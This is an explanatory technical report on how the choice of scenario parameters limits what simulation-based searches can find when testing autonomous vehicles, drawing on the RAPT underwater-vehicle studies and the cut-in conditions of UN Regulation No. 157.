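# How the Encoding of Test Scenarios Limits the Failures That Simulation Searches Can Find

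## How a scenario becomes a set of numbers to search

Engineers who build self-driving cars, unmanned aircraft, underwater vehicles and autonomous weapons test the control software in simulation before running it on hardware. The software steers a simulated vehicle through a computer model of the road, sea or airspace, and testers record whether the vehicle did its job without harm. Each run covers one situation, and *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021), a review of 86 papers, calls the number of situations that a driving system may meet "virtually infinite". Many testers therefore use a search program, which tries some situations and uses the results to choose the next ones, in the hope of finding failures sooner than random choice would.

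A search program works on numbers, so somebody must first decide which features of a scenario become numbers, what range each can take, and how to turn the numbers back into something the simulator can run. These decisions limit which failures the program can find, however it searches.

In this report, a scenario is one complete test situation, made up of the surroundings, the other actors, the mission and how events unfold. The system under test is the autonomy software or vehicle whose behaviour the testers examine. The simulation budget is the number of runs they can carry out, and it can be small. In *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, a doctoral dissertation that grew out of work for US naval test ranges, Mullins (2018) points out that a simulated mission may last several hours and that some autonomy software cannot run faster than real time.

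### One obstacle, two numbers

In a small example from the dissertation, an unmanned underwater vehicle travels from a launch point to a goal and then returns to a recovery point, in an area with a single five-sided obstacle. The search may change only the obstacle's X and Y coordinates. Mullins scores each run on whether the vehicle reached the goal and whether it reached the recovery point, which gives four possible outcomes: total success (both), mission success (goal only), safety success (recovery point only) and total failure (neither).

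Each coordinate is a scenario parameter, a value that the search may change. The ordered pair (X, Y) is a parameter vector. It specifies one scenario completely because the scenario encoding, the rule that turns the pair into a runnable simulation, supplies everything else.

The encoding fixes the launch point, the goal and the recovery point. It allows only one obstacle, which has a fixed shape and size and does not move. It also fixes the simulator's assumptions about the current, the time of day, the starting battery charge and the range of the vehicle's sonar. These are frozen variables, meaning features of the scenario that the search never changes. Several of them matter to a real vehicle, and Mullins's full study of an underwater mission turns some of them into parameters. The reach of an encoding is the set of all scenarios it can express. Here, that is every placement of one pentagon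 in one mission.

Colouring each point of the map by the outcome of the run with the obstacle at that point produces patches of the same outcome. Moving the obstacle a little within a patch doesn't change the outcome, but at the edge a small shift can make the vehicle take another path and miss its goal. Such an edge is a performance boundary, a place in the search space where a small change to the scenario changes the outcome. Mullins prefers to search for boundaries over worst cases, arguing that testers learn little from runs deep inside a patch, where the vehicle will almost surely succeed or almost surely fail. Two neighbouring runs on either side of an edge also give a clue to what changed the outcome.

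### The setup in symbols

Write x = (x₁, …, x_d) for a parameter vector with d entries, and X for the set of all vectors that the chosen ranges allow. The encoding is a function g that maps each x in X to a scenario g(x). The simulator runs the system under test in that scenario and returns a score f(g(x)). The score may be a category, like the four outcomes above, or a measured quantity, such as the closest distance between vehicle and obstacle. The reach is the image of X under g:

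g(X) = { g(x) : x ∈ X }

After each run, the search program adds the vector and its score to a list, and it chooses the next vector using only that list. It receives no description of the scenario and, in Mullins's setting, has no access to the autonomy software's internal reasoning. If the search is limited to N runs, the list ends at N entries.

An adaptive sampler chooses new vectors based on earlier scores. Testers usually compare it with a non-adaptive method such as a Sobol sequence, a list of points fixed in advance and spread evenly over X. One of Mullins's samplers starts with a random batch, then repeatedly draws many candidate vectors at random, rates each one, simulates the best-rated and adds their scores to the earlier ones. A candidate's rating is σᵃ · δᵇ, where σ measures how much the scores of the nearest tested vectors differ, δ is the mean distance to those vectors, and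 the exponents a and b set the balance between the two. Candidates rate highly where nearby runs ended differently and where runs are still sparse. Other samplers search for the worst score instead, often with genetic algorithms or other general-purpose optimisers.

### Functional, logical and concrete scenarios

Automotive engineers distinguish three levels of scenario, defined in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018). A functional scenario describes a situation in words, such as a car following a truck in the right lane of a two-lane motorway, in a curve. A logical scenario turns this into parameters with ranges, here the lane width, the curve radius and each vehicle's position along the lane. It may also include a probability distribution for each parameter and conditions that link parameters. Only a concrete scenario,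 which fixes one value for every parameter, can be run.

Engineers lose some details when they turn a scenario from words into ranges. Menzel and colleagues kept their parameter list short to fit the example in a paper, and they note that a real list would be much longer, since the truck alone could add its dimensions, weight and engine power. Any property the engineers leave off the list becomes a frozen variable, which the search cannot change.

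By the 2020s engineers were using these words in conflicting ways. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) gave them mathematical definitions. It defines a logical scenario as a map from a parameter space, a subset of ℝⁿ, to the set of concrete scenarios. This map is the function g above, and its image is the reach. Each parameter vector sets the opening scene and configures the models that move the actors, but the models come from a fixed set. If the model of the truck driver cannot brake hard, no vector produces a hard-braking truck, and the parameter list does not show this limit. The paper contrasts logical scenarios, which can vary only through their parameters, with abstract scenarios, which state constraints on what must happen and let everything else vary.

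With these pieces in place, there are four ways in which an encoding can spoil a search.

### Failures outside the reach

Suppose the underwater vehicle can steer around any single pentagon but gets stuck between two that form a pocket. No pair (X, Y) puts a second obstacle in the water, so the search will miss this failure no matter how many runs it makes. A better sampler would not help, because every sampler draws from the same g(X). The finished map would still look thorough, with dense sampling and sharp boundaries.

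A toy encoding from Neurohr and colleagues' 2025 paper shows two ways a scenario can be out of a search's reach. A car moves along a line, and its position at time t is x · t, so the single parameter x is its speed. Since x ranges from 1 to 3, the search can try a run at speed 2 but not one at speed 4. Testers can include speed 4 by widening the range. Widening it would not include a car that accelerates from speed 1 to speed 3, even though both speeds are in the range, because the encoding has no parameter for a change of speed.

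Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2020) state in *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* that a search guided by a danger score can find only dangers that the chosen parameters influence and that the simulator computes accurately. For example, heavy rain can degrade a car's camera. If the simulator models this effect but the encoding fixes the weather as dry, the search can find the resulting failures once a rain parameter is added. If the simulator doesn't model the effect, adding a rain parameter enlarges the search space without revealing new failures, so the fix has to be made in the simulator.

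Testers mostly choose the parameters by hand. *SPHINX* (2026), a paper on generating driving scenarios, says that search methods find targeted failures but that a manually designed search space constrains what they discover. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) says that the choice of parameters generally does not draw directly on crash records. Both remarks come from surveys of earlier work, and neither includes a count of the failures that testers missed. The limit follows from the definition of reach, but its effect in practice has to be measured and differs between encodings.

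### Failures that fill too little of the space

The natural response is to free more variables, and each new parameter has a cost. Let every parameter have a range of length 1, and let the system fail only when all d parameters fall within one particular tenth of their ranges at the same time. The failing vectors then fill a share 0.1ᵈ of the space, and N uniform random samples hit them N × 0.1ᵈ times on average. For a budget of 10,000 runs:

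| Parameters (d) | Failing share of the space | Expected hits in 10,000 runs | Chance of no hit at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 100 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | under 0.01% |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 99% |

With three parameters, the testers collect about ten failures and can start to study them. With six, 99 out of 100 test campaigns end without any, and the testers would need about three million runs for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

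The calculation assumes that the failure occurs only when every parameter is in its narrow band, which is often untrue. If an encoding has 18 parameters and the failure depends on only three of them, the other fifteen can take any value, and the failing region's share of the search space stays at one in a thousand. That share depends on how many parameters must be in their bands at once, which testers rarely know in advance.

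Surplus parameters still make the search worse because they distort the distances between vectors. Mullins took a test function with three inputs and added up to ten more that had no effect on the result. The sampler described above soon did little better than evenly spread Sobol points, because two vectors could now be far apart just by differing in irrelevant inputs. It lost about 90% of its precision in placing samples near the boundaries, while a variant that rescaled each input by its estimated influence lost about 15%.

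An adaptive sampler can improve on the figures in the table, but only after it finds its first failure. When the score is a category, the disagreement term σ in Mullins's rating is zero wherever the nearest runs all ended the same way. The rating is a product, so it is then zero too, no matter how few runs have been made in that part of the space. As long as every run has succeeded, all candidates rate zero and the sampler draws at random, so the table applies to it. Once a run fails, the surrounding vectors rate above zero, new runs gather there, and the sampler can follow the boundary around the failing region.

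If each run returns a graded score, such as the closest distance to the obstacle, instead of only hit or miss, a shrinking distance can lead the sampler towards a collision before any has occurred. The score gives no guidance where it stays constant, which software testing researchers call neutrality. *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (2025), a replication study, defines neutrality as the presence of plateaus, on which a search can move about for a long time without changing the score.

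Following a boundary also takes more samples with each added dimension, even when the boundary is easy to hit. In Mullins's tests on functions with exactly known boundaries, the sampler converged in under 1,000 samples with two parameters but needed more than 10,000 with three to cover 90% of the boundaries. The competing methods covered about half as much.

Neurohr and colleagues' 2020 paper raises the possibility that the critical scenarios form several disconnected regions, and that an optimiser misses some of them entirely. It suggests repeating the search from different starting points or with different step lengths. A regular grid can also miss failures, because five evenly spaced values per parameter leave gaps of a quarter of the range, and the failure region in the example, a tenth of the range wide, can fit inside one.

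### Neighbouring vectors with unrelated scenarios

Adaptive samplers depend on nearby vectors giving similar scenarios, and whether they do depends on g. In the one-obstacle example, changing X by one metre moves the obstacle by one metre, so nearby vectors give similar scenarios.

Testers can also encode the obstacle's position as a single integer by laying a grid of 100 by 100 cells over the area and numbering the cells row by row from 1 to 10,000. This encoding covers almost the same positions with one parameter instead of two. But cells 100 and 101 lie on opposite sides of the area, while cells 1 and 101 touch. A patch of failing positions ten cells wide and ten cells high becomes ten separate strips on the number line, with 90 passing numbers between one strip and the next. The patch still takes up 1 in 100 of the space, so random sampling does as well as before. The adaptive sampler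 does worse because finding one strip no longer leads it to the others. If the testers number the cells in random order, the failing numbers scatter, and a run at one number gives no information about the next.

The 2025 replication study uses the term ruggedness for a search space with many local optima and weakly correlated scores between neighbours. Ruggedness can come from the encoding, as with the random numbering, or from the system under test. Neurohr and colleagues observed in 2020 that scenario-based testing often assumes smoothness, meaning that slight changes in the parameters lead to slight changes in the property of interest. They doubted that this holds for vehicles whose perception uses machine learning, because minor changes in input can make such algorithms misclassify objects. Mullins goes further and treats an autonomous vehicle's performance as inherently discontinuous.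 A sampler can handle a performance boundary, which is a jump between two smooth regions, but it has no trend to follow if scores jump everywhere. When scores look erratic, replaying the scenarios from a few pairs of neighbouring vectors can help find the cause. If the scenarios have little in common, the encoding is at fault.

Some neighbours may not run at all. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) generates variations on a known driving failure. It separates invalid scenarios, which fail a check before the run or cannot execute reliably, from scenarios that run normally and produce no failure. A search that records an invalid scenario as a success counts it as safe without evidence, while a search that records it as a failure uses up runs tracing the limits of the simulator.

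### Scenarios that produce false failures

In the one-obstacle example, the two coordinates can place the pentagon on the recovery point. The vehicle then cannot return, whatever its software does. If this run is scored like any other, it counts as a failed return, and a sampler that looks for boundaries will find a sharp edge around the recovery point and keep sampling there.

Testers guard against this with a validity constraint, a rule that rejects impossible or unfair scenarios. Mullins's full study discarded such runs. Checking a scenario before running it saves computing time, because the check takes almost none, while a run discarded afterwards has already used its share.

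Many constraints tie parameters to one another. In the motorway example, the word "follows" requires the truck's position to be greater than the car's. If both positions range uniformly over the same stretch of lane, half of all vectors put the truck behind the car, and some put both vehicles in the same place. The 2018 definition of a logical scenario allows such conditions. According to Neurohr and colleagues' 2025 paper, practitioners did not adopt that part, and it was not included in OpenSCENARIO, the industry's standard format for describing scenarios.

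A constraint can also be too strict. Suppose the testers forbid any obstacle within 200 metres of the recovery point. The rule removes the impossible placements, but also some awkward ones that competent software could get past. The search can no longer find any real failures in those scenarios.

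## An underwater vehicle tested with 6, 18 and 13 parameters

The one-obstacle example is simplified from a larger project, the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT), which is test software that the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built for the US Department of Defense. Naval test ranges can afford only a few live trials of an unmanned underwater vehicle, so RAPT first runs the vehicle's software through many simulated missions. It looks for performance boundaries and recommends pairs of similar scenarios with different outcomes, which the range can then repeat in the water.

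The RAPT team encoded its underwater missions in several ways:

| Version | Parameters | What the search could vary |
|---|---|---|
| Article of 2017 | 6 | Positions of three large obstacles |
| Main simulation study | 18 | Positions of obstacles and zones, start time, transmission window, order of tasks |
| Field trial, November 2017 | 13 | As in the main study, without three small obstacles but with the starting battery charge |
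| Noise study | 5 | Start time, positions of one obstacle and one forbidden zone |
| Study with a copied controller | 7 | Positions of three obstacles, starting battery charge |

The team also changed the vehicle's software, its simulated sonar and the sampler between versions, so the encoding alone does not explain why two versions gave different outcomes.

### Six coordinates

*Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) describes a mission in which the vehicle crosses a 2 km operating area to a goal and returns to a recovery point before its battery runs out. The area contains three square obstacles, 400 m on a side. The search can move each obstacle east or north, so the parameter vector is (E₁, N₁, E₂, N₂, E₃, N₃). The start, goal, recovery point, and number and size of the obstacles stay the same in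 every run.

With these six coordinates, a search can find failures that a single pentagon cannot produce. Two squares can form a pocket, and three side by side make a wall 1,200 m long, which the vehicle may not have enough charge to go around. No coordinate controls time, so the search cannot find failures that depend on when something happens.

The team scored each run pass or fail on reaching the goal and on reaching the recovery point. It also tried replacing these two scores with four measurements: the closest distance to each point and the fuel left at each closest approach. The measurements might reveal kinds of behaviour that the pass/fail scores do not distinguish.

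The vehicle's software was deliberately simple. It used Tangent Bug, a method that heads for the goal and follows the edge of any obstacle in the way, and it turned for home once the remaining distance exceeded what the battery allowed. Mullins and colleagues explain that they wanted software with boundaries to find rather than good decision-making. The failures therefore help to judge the search, but not to estimate how often a real naval vehicle would fail.

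### Eighteen parameters

Mullins reports the main study in his dissertation. The team chose the parameters with test engineers at the Naval Undersea Warfare Center in Keyport, Washington, who wanted a realistic trial for a medium-sized vehicle. The operating area is now 3 km by 3 km. The vehicle has to follow a set of waypoints, hold its position in each of three mission areas, and surface in a transmission area during a set time window. It must also finish within an overall time limit, avoid the obstacles, keep out of a no-go area and return to a recovery circle with a radius of 15 m.

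| Feature | Parameters | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Start time | 1 | Midnight to noon |
| Opening of the transmission window | 1 | 30 to 60 minutes after the start |
| Length of the transmission window | 1 | 30 to 60 minutes |
| Centre of the transmission area | 2 | Western half of the operating area |
| Centre of the no-go area | 2 | Southeastern quarter |
| Three small triangular obstacles, 50 m to a side | 6 | Anywhere in the operating area |
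| Two barriers, 700 m by 40 m | 4 | Within 400 m of the north–south centre line |
| Order of the three mission areas | 1 | All six possible orders |

Any variable missing from this table is frozen. The waypoints, mission areas and recovery point stay in the same places. The search can shift the barriers but not rotate them, nothing else in the water moves under its own power, and the vehicle always starts with the same charge. The sonar range is fixed at 100 m, a tenth of the range in the 2017 version, where it was also fixed.

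The tidal current also follows a fixed curve, running northeast at 3 m/s at 2 a.m. and southwest at 3 m/s at noon. The start time only determines which part of the curve the vehicle encounters. Since the vehicle's top speed is 3 m/s, it cannot make headway against the current at its peaks.

The six-coordinate encoding has neither a time window nor a no-go area, so it cannot express the following two scenarios from the study. In both, the vehicle fails to get past the barriers and heads for the transmission area. In one, a shorter time window makes it give up on the barriers sooner, which saves enough fuel to finish all its tasks later. It then gets stuck between the no-go area and the barriers until its low battery makes it cut through the no-go area to reach the recovery point, so the run counts as a mission success and a safety failure. In the other, the vehicle gets home safely with the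 mission unfinished.

The software in this study was again poor by design. It steered with a potential field, in which the goal pulls the vehicle and obstacles push it away, so the vehicle can get stuck where the forces cancel. Mullins writes that the weak decision-making was meant to spread the runs more evenly over the four outcomes. This gives the sampler many boundaries to find. A competent system might fail in only a few small regions of the same space, which would test the search harder.

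### The cost of each added parameter

Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive generation of challenging scenarios for testing and evaluation of autonomous vehicles* that a realistic test space has too many dimensions, and high-fidelity simulation takes too much computation, for exhaustive or uniform sampling. With 18 parameters, two values each give 2¹⁸, or 262,144, combinations, and three values each give about 387 million.

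Mullins tested an adaptive sampler on artificial functions with known boundaries. One of these functions is built by scattering seed points over the space, giving each a category, and assigning every other location the category of its nearest seed, which produces patches with sharp edges. On functions of this kind, going from two inputs to three increased the number of samples needed more than tenfold.

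That comparison comes from his text, which is safer to rely on than the accompanying table. The table lists nearly identical results for two different functions of two inputs, with the sampler reaching a precision of 19.2% and covering 59.2% of the boundaries after 1,000 samples in both cases. Functions with different shapes would hardly agree so closely, so a copying error seems likely. The table also lists the sampler as converging after 500 samples on one of these functions. That is inconsistent with 59.2% coverage after 1,000 samples if convergence means covering 90% of the boundaries, as it did in the 2017 article.

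The sampler also gets slower as the number of runs grows. The 2017 version used Gaussian process regression, a statistical model that predicts the score at untested points and how uncertain each prediction is. Its computing time grows with the cube of the number of runs, so with ten times as many runs it takes about a thousand times as long. The sampler in the 18-parameter study rates candidates by their nearest tested neighbours, and its computing time grows only a little faster than the number of runs. Mullins left the Gaussian process version out of his tests with many inputs because it took too much computing.

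### Weighting parameters by their influence

When Mullins added useless inputs to a test function, the plain sampler lost most of its precision, while a version that weighted each input by its estimated influence kept most of it.

The weighting works in four steps:

1. After a batch of runs, fit a classification tree to all the results so far. A classification tree sorts the runs by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the mission started before 3 a.m., until runs with the same outcome end up together.
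2. Give each parameter an importance, which is high if questions about that parameter do much of the sorting.
3. Rescale every parameter to run from 0 to 1 and multiply it by its importance.
4. Find each candidate's nearest neighbours in the rescaled space and compute the usual rating from them.

When a run has several scores, each score gets its own tree and its own importances. The final rating is the average over the M scores:

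rating(x) = (1/M) · Σᵢ r(x ∘ vᵢ)

Here r is the plain nearest-neighbour rating, vᵢ is the list of importances for score i, and ∘ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. To test this, Mullins joined four functions of two inputs each into one system with eight inputs and four outputs. The plain sampler performed much worse when it searched all four outputs at once. The weighted sampler also did somewhat worse, but it still beat the Sobol sequence.

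Suppose the start time has an importance of 0.30 and the east–west position of a small obstacle has an importance of 0.02. Two scenarios that differ only in having the obstacle at opposite ends of its range are 1 × 0.02 = 0.02 apart. Two scenarios that differ only by 72 minutes of start time, a tenth of its range, are 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.03 apart. The sampler therefore treats moving the obstacle across the whole operating area as a smaller change than starting 72 minutes later, and it puts its next runs where the start time differs.

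This is the right choice if the obstacle never matters. But importance is an average over the runs so far, and a small obstacle can matter a great deal in one place. Suppose it causes a failure only when it stands in a particular gap 100 m square. That gap is one 900th of the operating area, so the obstacle's position makes no difference in 899 of every 900 scenarios, and splitting on it barely improves the tree. The weighted sampler still draws the position at random over the full range, so it can still find the failure by chance. However, it treats runs with the obstacle inside and outside the gap as neighbours, so it cannot home in on the gap. Separate importances for each score protect a parameter that affects only one score, but not one that affects the outcome only in one region.

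Mullins also considered removing from the search any parameters that had no influence. That would turn them into frozen variables, and a failure that depends on one of them could then be beyond the search's reach.

### A million runs with each method

The team submitted two million runs to a computing cluster in batches of 10,000, half chosen with a Sobol sequence and half with the weighted sampler. It kept 850,000 of the Sobol runs and 883,000 of the weighted ones, so 15% and about 12% gave no information about the vehicle. Mullins attributes the losses to parameter settings that made a scenario invalid, for example by placing an obstacle over the recovery point.

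The true boundaries in the 18-parameter space are unknown, so he could not calculate what share of them each method had found, and he compared the two sets of runs with each other instead. The adaptive set had 20% fewer samples on the most common type of boundary, between runs that only got home safely and runs that failed completely, but at least 50% more on each of the other types. The average distance between a run and its nearest neighbour with a different outcome was about 10% shorter. The sampler therefore mainly provided more examples of rare transitions, and it located the boundaries only slightly more precisely than evenly spread points did.

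It is hard to tell how sharply that is. Mullins converts a distance of 0.01 in the normalised space into physical units. If every parameter runs from 0 to 1, a step of 0.01 should be 1% of its range, but his figures are far larger:

| Parameter | 1% of its range | Mullins's figure for 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Start time | 432 s | 1,636.8 s |
| Transmission time | 18 s | 783 s |
| Position of a small obstacle | 30 m | 457.12 m |
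| Position of a barrier | 8 m east–west, up to 30 m north–south | 152.5 m |

No single factor converts one column into the other. The columns differ by a factor of 3.8 for the start time, 15 for the small obstacles and 43 for the transmission time. Mullins writes that he normalised each input according to its sampling distribution, but he does not give the formula. He may also have used the importance weights, which would make a parameter with little influence move further to cover the same weighted distance. That would fit the small obstacles, which had little influence, but it fits the transmission window less well, because he describes its timing as highly sensitive.

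Whichever formula is used, the conversion limits what an engineer can learn by comparing two scenarios. By his figures, two scenarios 0.01 apart could differ by 27 minutes in start time, or by nearly half a kilometre in the position of an obstacle 50 m wide. If one succeeds and the other fails, there are several possible causes.

### A cheaper stand-in for the vehicle's software

Testers can also do more runs if each run takes less time. In the seven-parameter study, Mullins trained a small neural network to copy the decisions of the vehicle's software. The network steers the simulated vehicle while the original software records what it would have done at each moment. The network then trains on the moments where its decisions differed most from the software's. The trained network makes decisions about a hundred times faster than the original software.

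After training on 250 scenarios, the network reached the same outcome as the original software in about 84% of cases. When Mullins ran both on 5,000 new scenarios, 86.8% of the network's boundary regions matched those of the original. About 95% of the disagreements lay close to a boundary. He proposed using the network to search for boundaries and checking only the promising scenarios with the original software, which could cut several thousand slow runs to a few hundred.

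The network saves time but doesn't widen the range of scenarios the search can cover, because it was trained only on scenarios that the same seven parameters can express. It was least reliable at predicting when the vehicle would abandon its mission and return home. A search that relies on the network could miss boundaries around that decision, and would never run the original software in those scenarios to correct the mistake.

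### Thirteen parameters for a real vehicle

In November 2017 the team tested RAPT's scenarios in the water at Keyport, using an Iver2, a torpedo-shaped vehicle about 1.5 m long and weighing about 27 kg. For this trial, the team removed the three small obstacles from the encoding, which eliminated six parameters, and added one for the starting battery charge.

The 13-parameter encoding omits the obstacles because a sensitivity analysis found that they did not change the vehicle's behaviour often enough to justify six parameters. With 13 parameters instead of 18, the same number of runs covers the space far better. However, the decision relies on the same kind of average as the importance weights. Its effect is also harsher, because omitting obstacles prevents them from ever appearing in the gap, whereas weakly weighted obstacles still appear there occasionally.

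A parameter's influence can also change from one encoding to the next. Mullins lists the order of the mission areas as highly sensitive in the 18-parameter study but weak in the field version. He doesn't explain the difference, but one possible reason is that the team shrank the operating area and moved its elements closer together to keep missions under 30 minutes, so visiting the areas in a bad order wasted less fuel.

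In the 18-parameter study, every vehicle started with the same battery charge, so the search could not reveal its effect. The field version varied the starting charge, which turned out to be one of the main influences on mission success. Vehicles that started with more than 16% of capacity nearly always completed the mission, unless the transmission window closed before they could arrive.

The team also replaced the barriers with no-go areas of the same size, because it could not put a 700 m obstacle in the water and the Iver2 had no sonar that could detect one. The software treated these areas as obstacles and detected them with a simulated sonar. Hitting an obstacle ended a vehicle's run in the 18-parameter study, but a vehicle that crossed a no-go area failed on safety and continued its mission.

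Of the 150,000 scenarios the team generated, 123,000 ran to completion. The vehicle completed its mission in 93% of these runs and broke a safety rule in 57%, so it did both in at least half. Mullins attributes the high completion rate to the smaller area, where obstacles and current put less strain on the vehicle. The new collision rule probably contributed, since a vehicle can now pass through a barrier and still finish. The percentages are also a poor guide to how often the vehicle would fail at sea, because the adaptive sampler chose 120,000 of the 150,000 scenarios and was designed to favour those near boundaries.

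Most of the collisions happened near the waypoints or on the path between them. Many pairs of runs on the safety boundary were less informative than they looked, because the vehicle made the same decisions and followed almost the same route both times but clipped the edge of a no-go area in one run.

### Randomness that the parameters do not control

Near misses of this kind became common once the team made the simulation more realistic. An underwater vehicle has no satellite navigation while submerged, so it estimates its position from its own motion, and the estimate drifts. The team added this drift and random disturbances of the current to the simulation. Both vary from run to run and neither is a parameter, so the vector x no longer determines the score f(g(x)), and two runs of the same scenario can end differently.

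The noise study measured the effect with five parameters and 40,000 scenarios, each run ten times. *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley, 2019) shows one scenario that ended in total success on the first run, safety success on the second and mission success on the third. The vehicle's software made the same decisions each time but ignored the error in its estimated position, so it sometimes missed a mission area or strayed into a forbidden one. As the team increased the drift, the boundaries between outcomes widened until the method classified the whole test space as boundary. Running each scenario ten times also means that the same number of simulation runs covers only a tenth as many scenarios.

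When Mullins and colleagues grouped the runs by the closest distance to the waypoint and to the recovery point, instead of by pass and fail, the boundaries stayed in place however strong the drift. In missions that started between 2 and 3 a.m., when the current peaks, the vehicle sometimes judged its fuel too low and turned back early. The pass/fail score did not single out these missions, because it varied even more in other parts of the space. The closest distance to the survey area did jump sharply for them, which is the kind of change in decision that RAPT is meant to find. The encoding could express this scenario, but the pass/fail score would not have steered a search toward it in particular.

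### The tide at Keyport

The team had time for 24 runs in the water. It chose five pairs of scenarios, each on a boundary between two behaviours, and planned to run every scenario twice. Before the runs, it simulated 2,000 random variations of each chosen scenario. Most of the scenarios turned out to be much closer to a boundary than the original data had suggested, and some had a second boundary nearby that the search had missed. The team prepared modified versions of two pairs in case the real vehicle ended up on the wrong side of a boundary.

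To improve the simulator, it had also measured the vehicle's drag, buoyancy and battery use in the Chesapeake Bay and built new tide files from the records of measuring stations near Keyport, averaged over September and November. Mullins reports that in the water the tide files "had almost no relationship to the actual currents". The vehicle's speed also differed from the simulation. He writes in his overview that it ran faster than expected, but in his description of one of the pairs he writes that it ran slower. He concludes that together the errors made the vehicle behave as if it had a fuller battery and later time windows.

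The pair that tested how close to a no-go area the vehicle would go to reach a waypoint matched the simulation exactly. So did a pair in which the vehicle transmits before finishing its other tasks, although bad weather allowed only one run of each scenario. In a pair about abandoning a waypoint, the vehicle made the predicted choice but then followed a different route from the simulated one for the rest of the mission. The other two pairs depended on the length of the transmission window and on the starting charge. In each, both scenarios ended the same way, so no boundary appeared. The team switched to the modified versions, with different window lengths for one pair and less charge for the other, and the boundaries appeared. Mullins counts the trial as a success because every behaviour seen in the water had appeared either in the original search or among the random variations.

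The team had compensated for a wrong current by adjusting the battery and the time window, which were parameters, but the tide itself had never been one. Start time is the only parameter that affects the current. Because the transmission window opens relative to the start, starting an hour later has the same effect as shifting the whole tide curve by an hour. The search therefore covered timing errors in the tide files, within the 12-hour range of start times, but not a current that is stronger than the files predict or that flows in another direction. The random variations around the chosen scenarios also missed these cases, since they changed the same 13 parameters.

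Two more parameters, one for the strength of the current and one for its direction, would have made it possible to find such errors, but the search would have had 15 dimensions. Although the team would not have learned the real currents this way, it could have found out which of the five pairs depended on the tide files and then looked for pairs that still ended differently under another current.

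Based on the trial, Mullins also suggests a tool that would estimate the error during the tests and correct the remaining predictions. He reasons that an error of this kind shifts all the boundaries in the same way. That may be true for a vehicle that is always a little too fast. An error in the current is harder to correct, because the current can help the vehicle on the way out and slow it on the way home, so the size of the error can depend on the route.

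## The highway cut-in described by parameter ranges

The RAPT team picked its parameters for one vehicle at one test range. Carmakers and the authorities that approve their cars need scenarios that many organisations can run and compare. They often split traffic into a list of manoeuvres and write each one as a logical scenario with a few parameters. One such manoeuvre is the cut-in, in which another car moves into the lane just ahead of the automated car.

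The German research project PEGASUS helped develop this way of testing. Neurohr and colleagues describe a process based partly on PEGASUS, in which engineers collect scenario types, attach safety requirements, derive and run test cases, and use the results to argue that the car is safe. ISO 34502, an international standard published in 2022, describes a similar scenario-based evaluation. UN Regulation No. 157, which is binding in the countries that apply it, gives numbers for the cut-in itself.

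### The cut-in in UN Regulation No. 157

The regulation covers systems that keep a car in its lane for long periods without driver input, on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. It came into force on 22 January 2021, according to the United Nations treaty record, and at first allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. An amended version, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), has applied since 4 January 2023 and raises the limit to 130 km/h, but the older version is still in use. In *UN R157* (2026), OICA, the international carmakers' association, proposes amendments to both versions on incident reporting.

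Lexploria, a legal research site, carries the 2021 text, which obliges the system to avoid a collision with a car that cuts in under certain conditions. As an encoding, those conditions look like this:

| Parameter | Limit in the 2021 version |
|---|---|
| Speed of the automated car | Up to 60 km/h |
| Speed of the other car | Lower than the automated car's, and constant |
| Time for which the other car's sideways movement is visible before it intrudes into the lane | At least 0.72 s |
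| Time to collision when it intrudes | More than Δv / (2 · 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s |

Time to collision is how long the cars would take to touch if neither changed speed. It equals the gap between them divided by Δv, the difference in their speeds.

The formula describes a simple model driver. Suppose a driver starts to brake after a delay τ and then brakes at a constant rate a. The gap shrinks by Δv · τ during the delay and by Δv² / 2a while the braking removes the speed difference. The driver avoids the collision if the gap d is larger than the sum of the two. Dividing by Δv gives

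d / Δv > Δv / 2a + τ

With a = 6 m/s² and τ = 0.35 s, this is the regulation's condition. Cut-ins that satisfy it count as preventable, and the system fails if it collides in one. Governments and carmakers negotiated these terms. GlobalAutoRegs' document list *UN Regulation No. 157* includes a German paper on the reasons for the cut-in requirements and an OICA paper on when a car should be able to avoid a cut-in. Both date from the same week in February 2020, when delegates were still discussing the formula.

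For situations that the conditions do not cover, the 2021 version requires risks to be minimised at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could minimise them. The 2023 version sets out a general duty not to cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable.

### One cut-in with numbers

An automated car is travelling at 60 km/h when another car enters its lane 12 m ahead at a steady 30 km/h. The speed difference is 8.33 m/s, so the time to collision is 1.44 s. The system has to avoid this collision because the time is above the formula's threshold of 8.33/12 + 0.35 = 1.04 s, which corresponds to a gap of 8.7 m.

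Braking is enough to avoid a collision. The gap shrinks by 2.9 m during the 0.35 s delay, and removing the speed difference over the remaining 9.1 m takes a deceleration of 3.8 m/s². The other car still cuts in uncomfortably close, because at 60 km/h the regulation requires the system to stay 26.7 m behind the car in front.

The next table repeats the calculation for other gaps. Its last column uses a slower model driver, assumed here for comparison, who starts to brake after one second.

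| Gap | Time to collision | Braking needed after 0.35 s | Braking needed after 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 2.40 s | 2.0 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² |
| 15 m | 1.80 s | 2.9 m/s² | 5.2 m/s² |
| 12 m | 1.44 s | 3.8 m/s² | 9.5 m/s² |
| 10 m | 1.20 s | 4.9 m/s² | 20.8 m/s² |
| 8 m | 0.96 s | 6.8 m/s² | Cars touch before braking starts |

If both drivers can brake at up to 6 m/s², the faster-reacting one prevents every collision down to a gap of 8.7 m and the slower one only down to 14.1 m. Whether a scenario between those two gaps counts as preventable therefore depends only on which driver is assumed.

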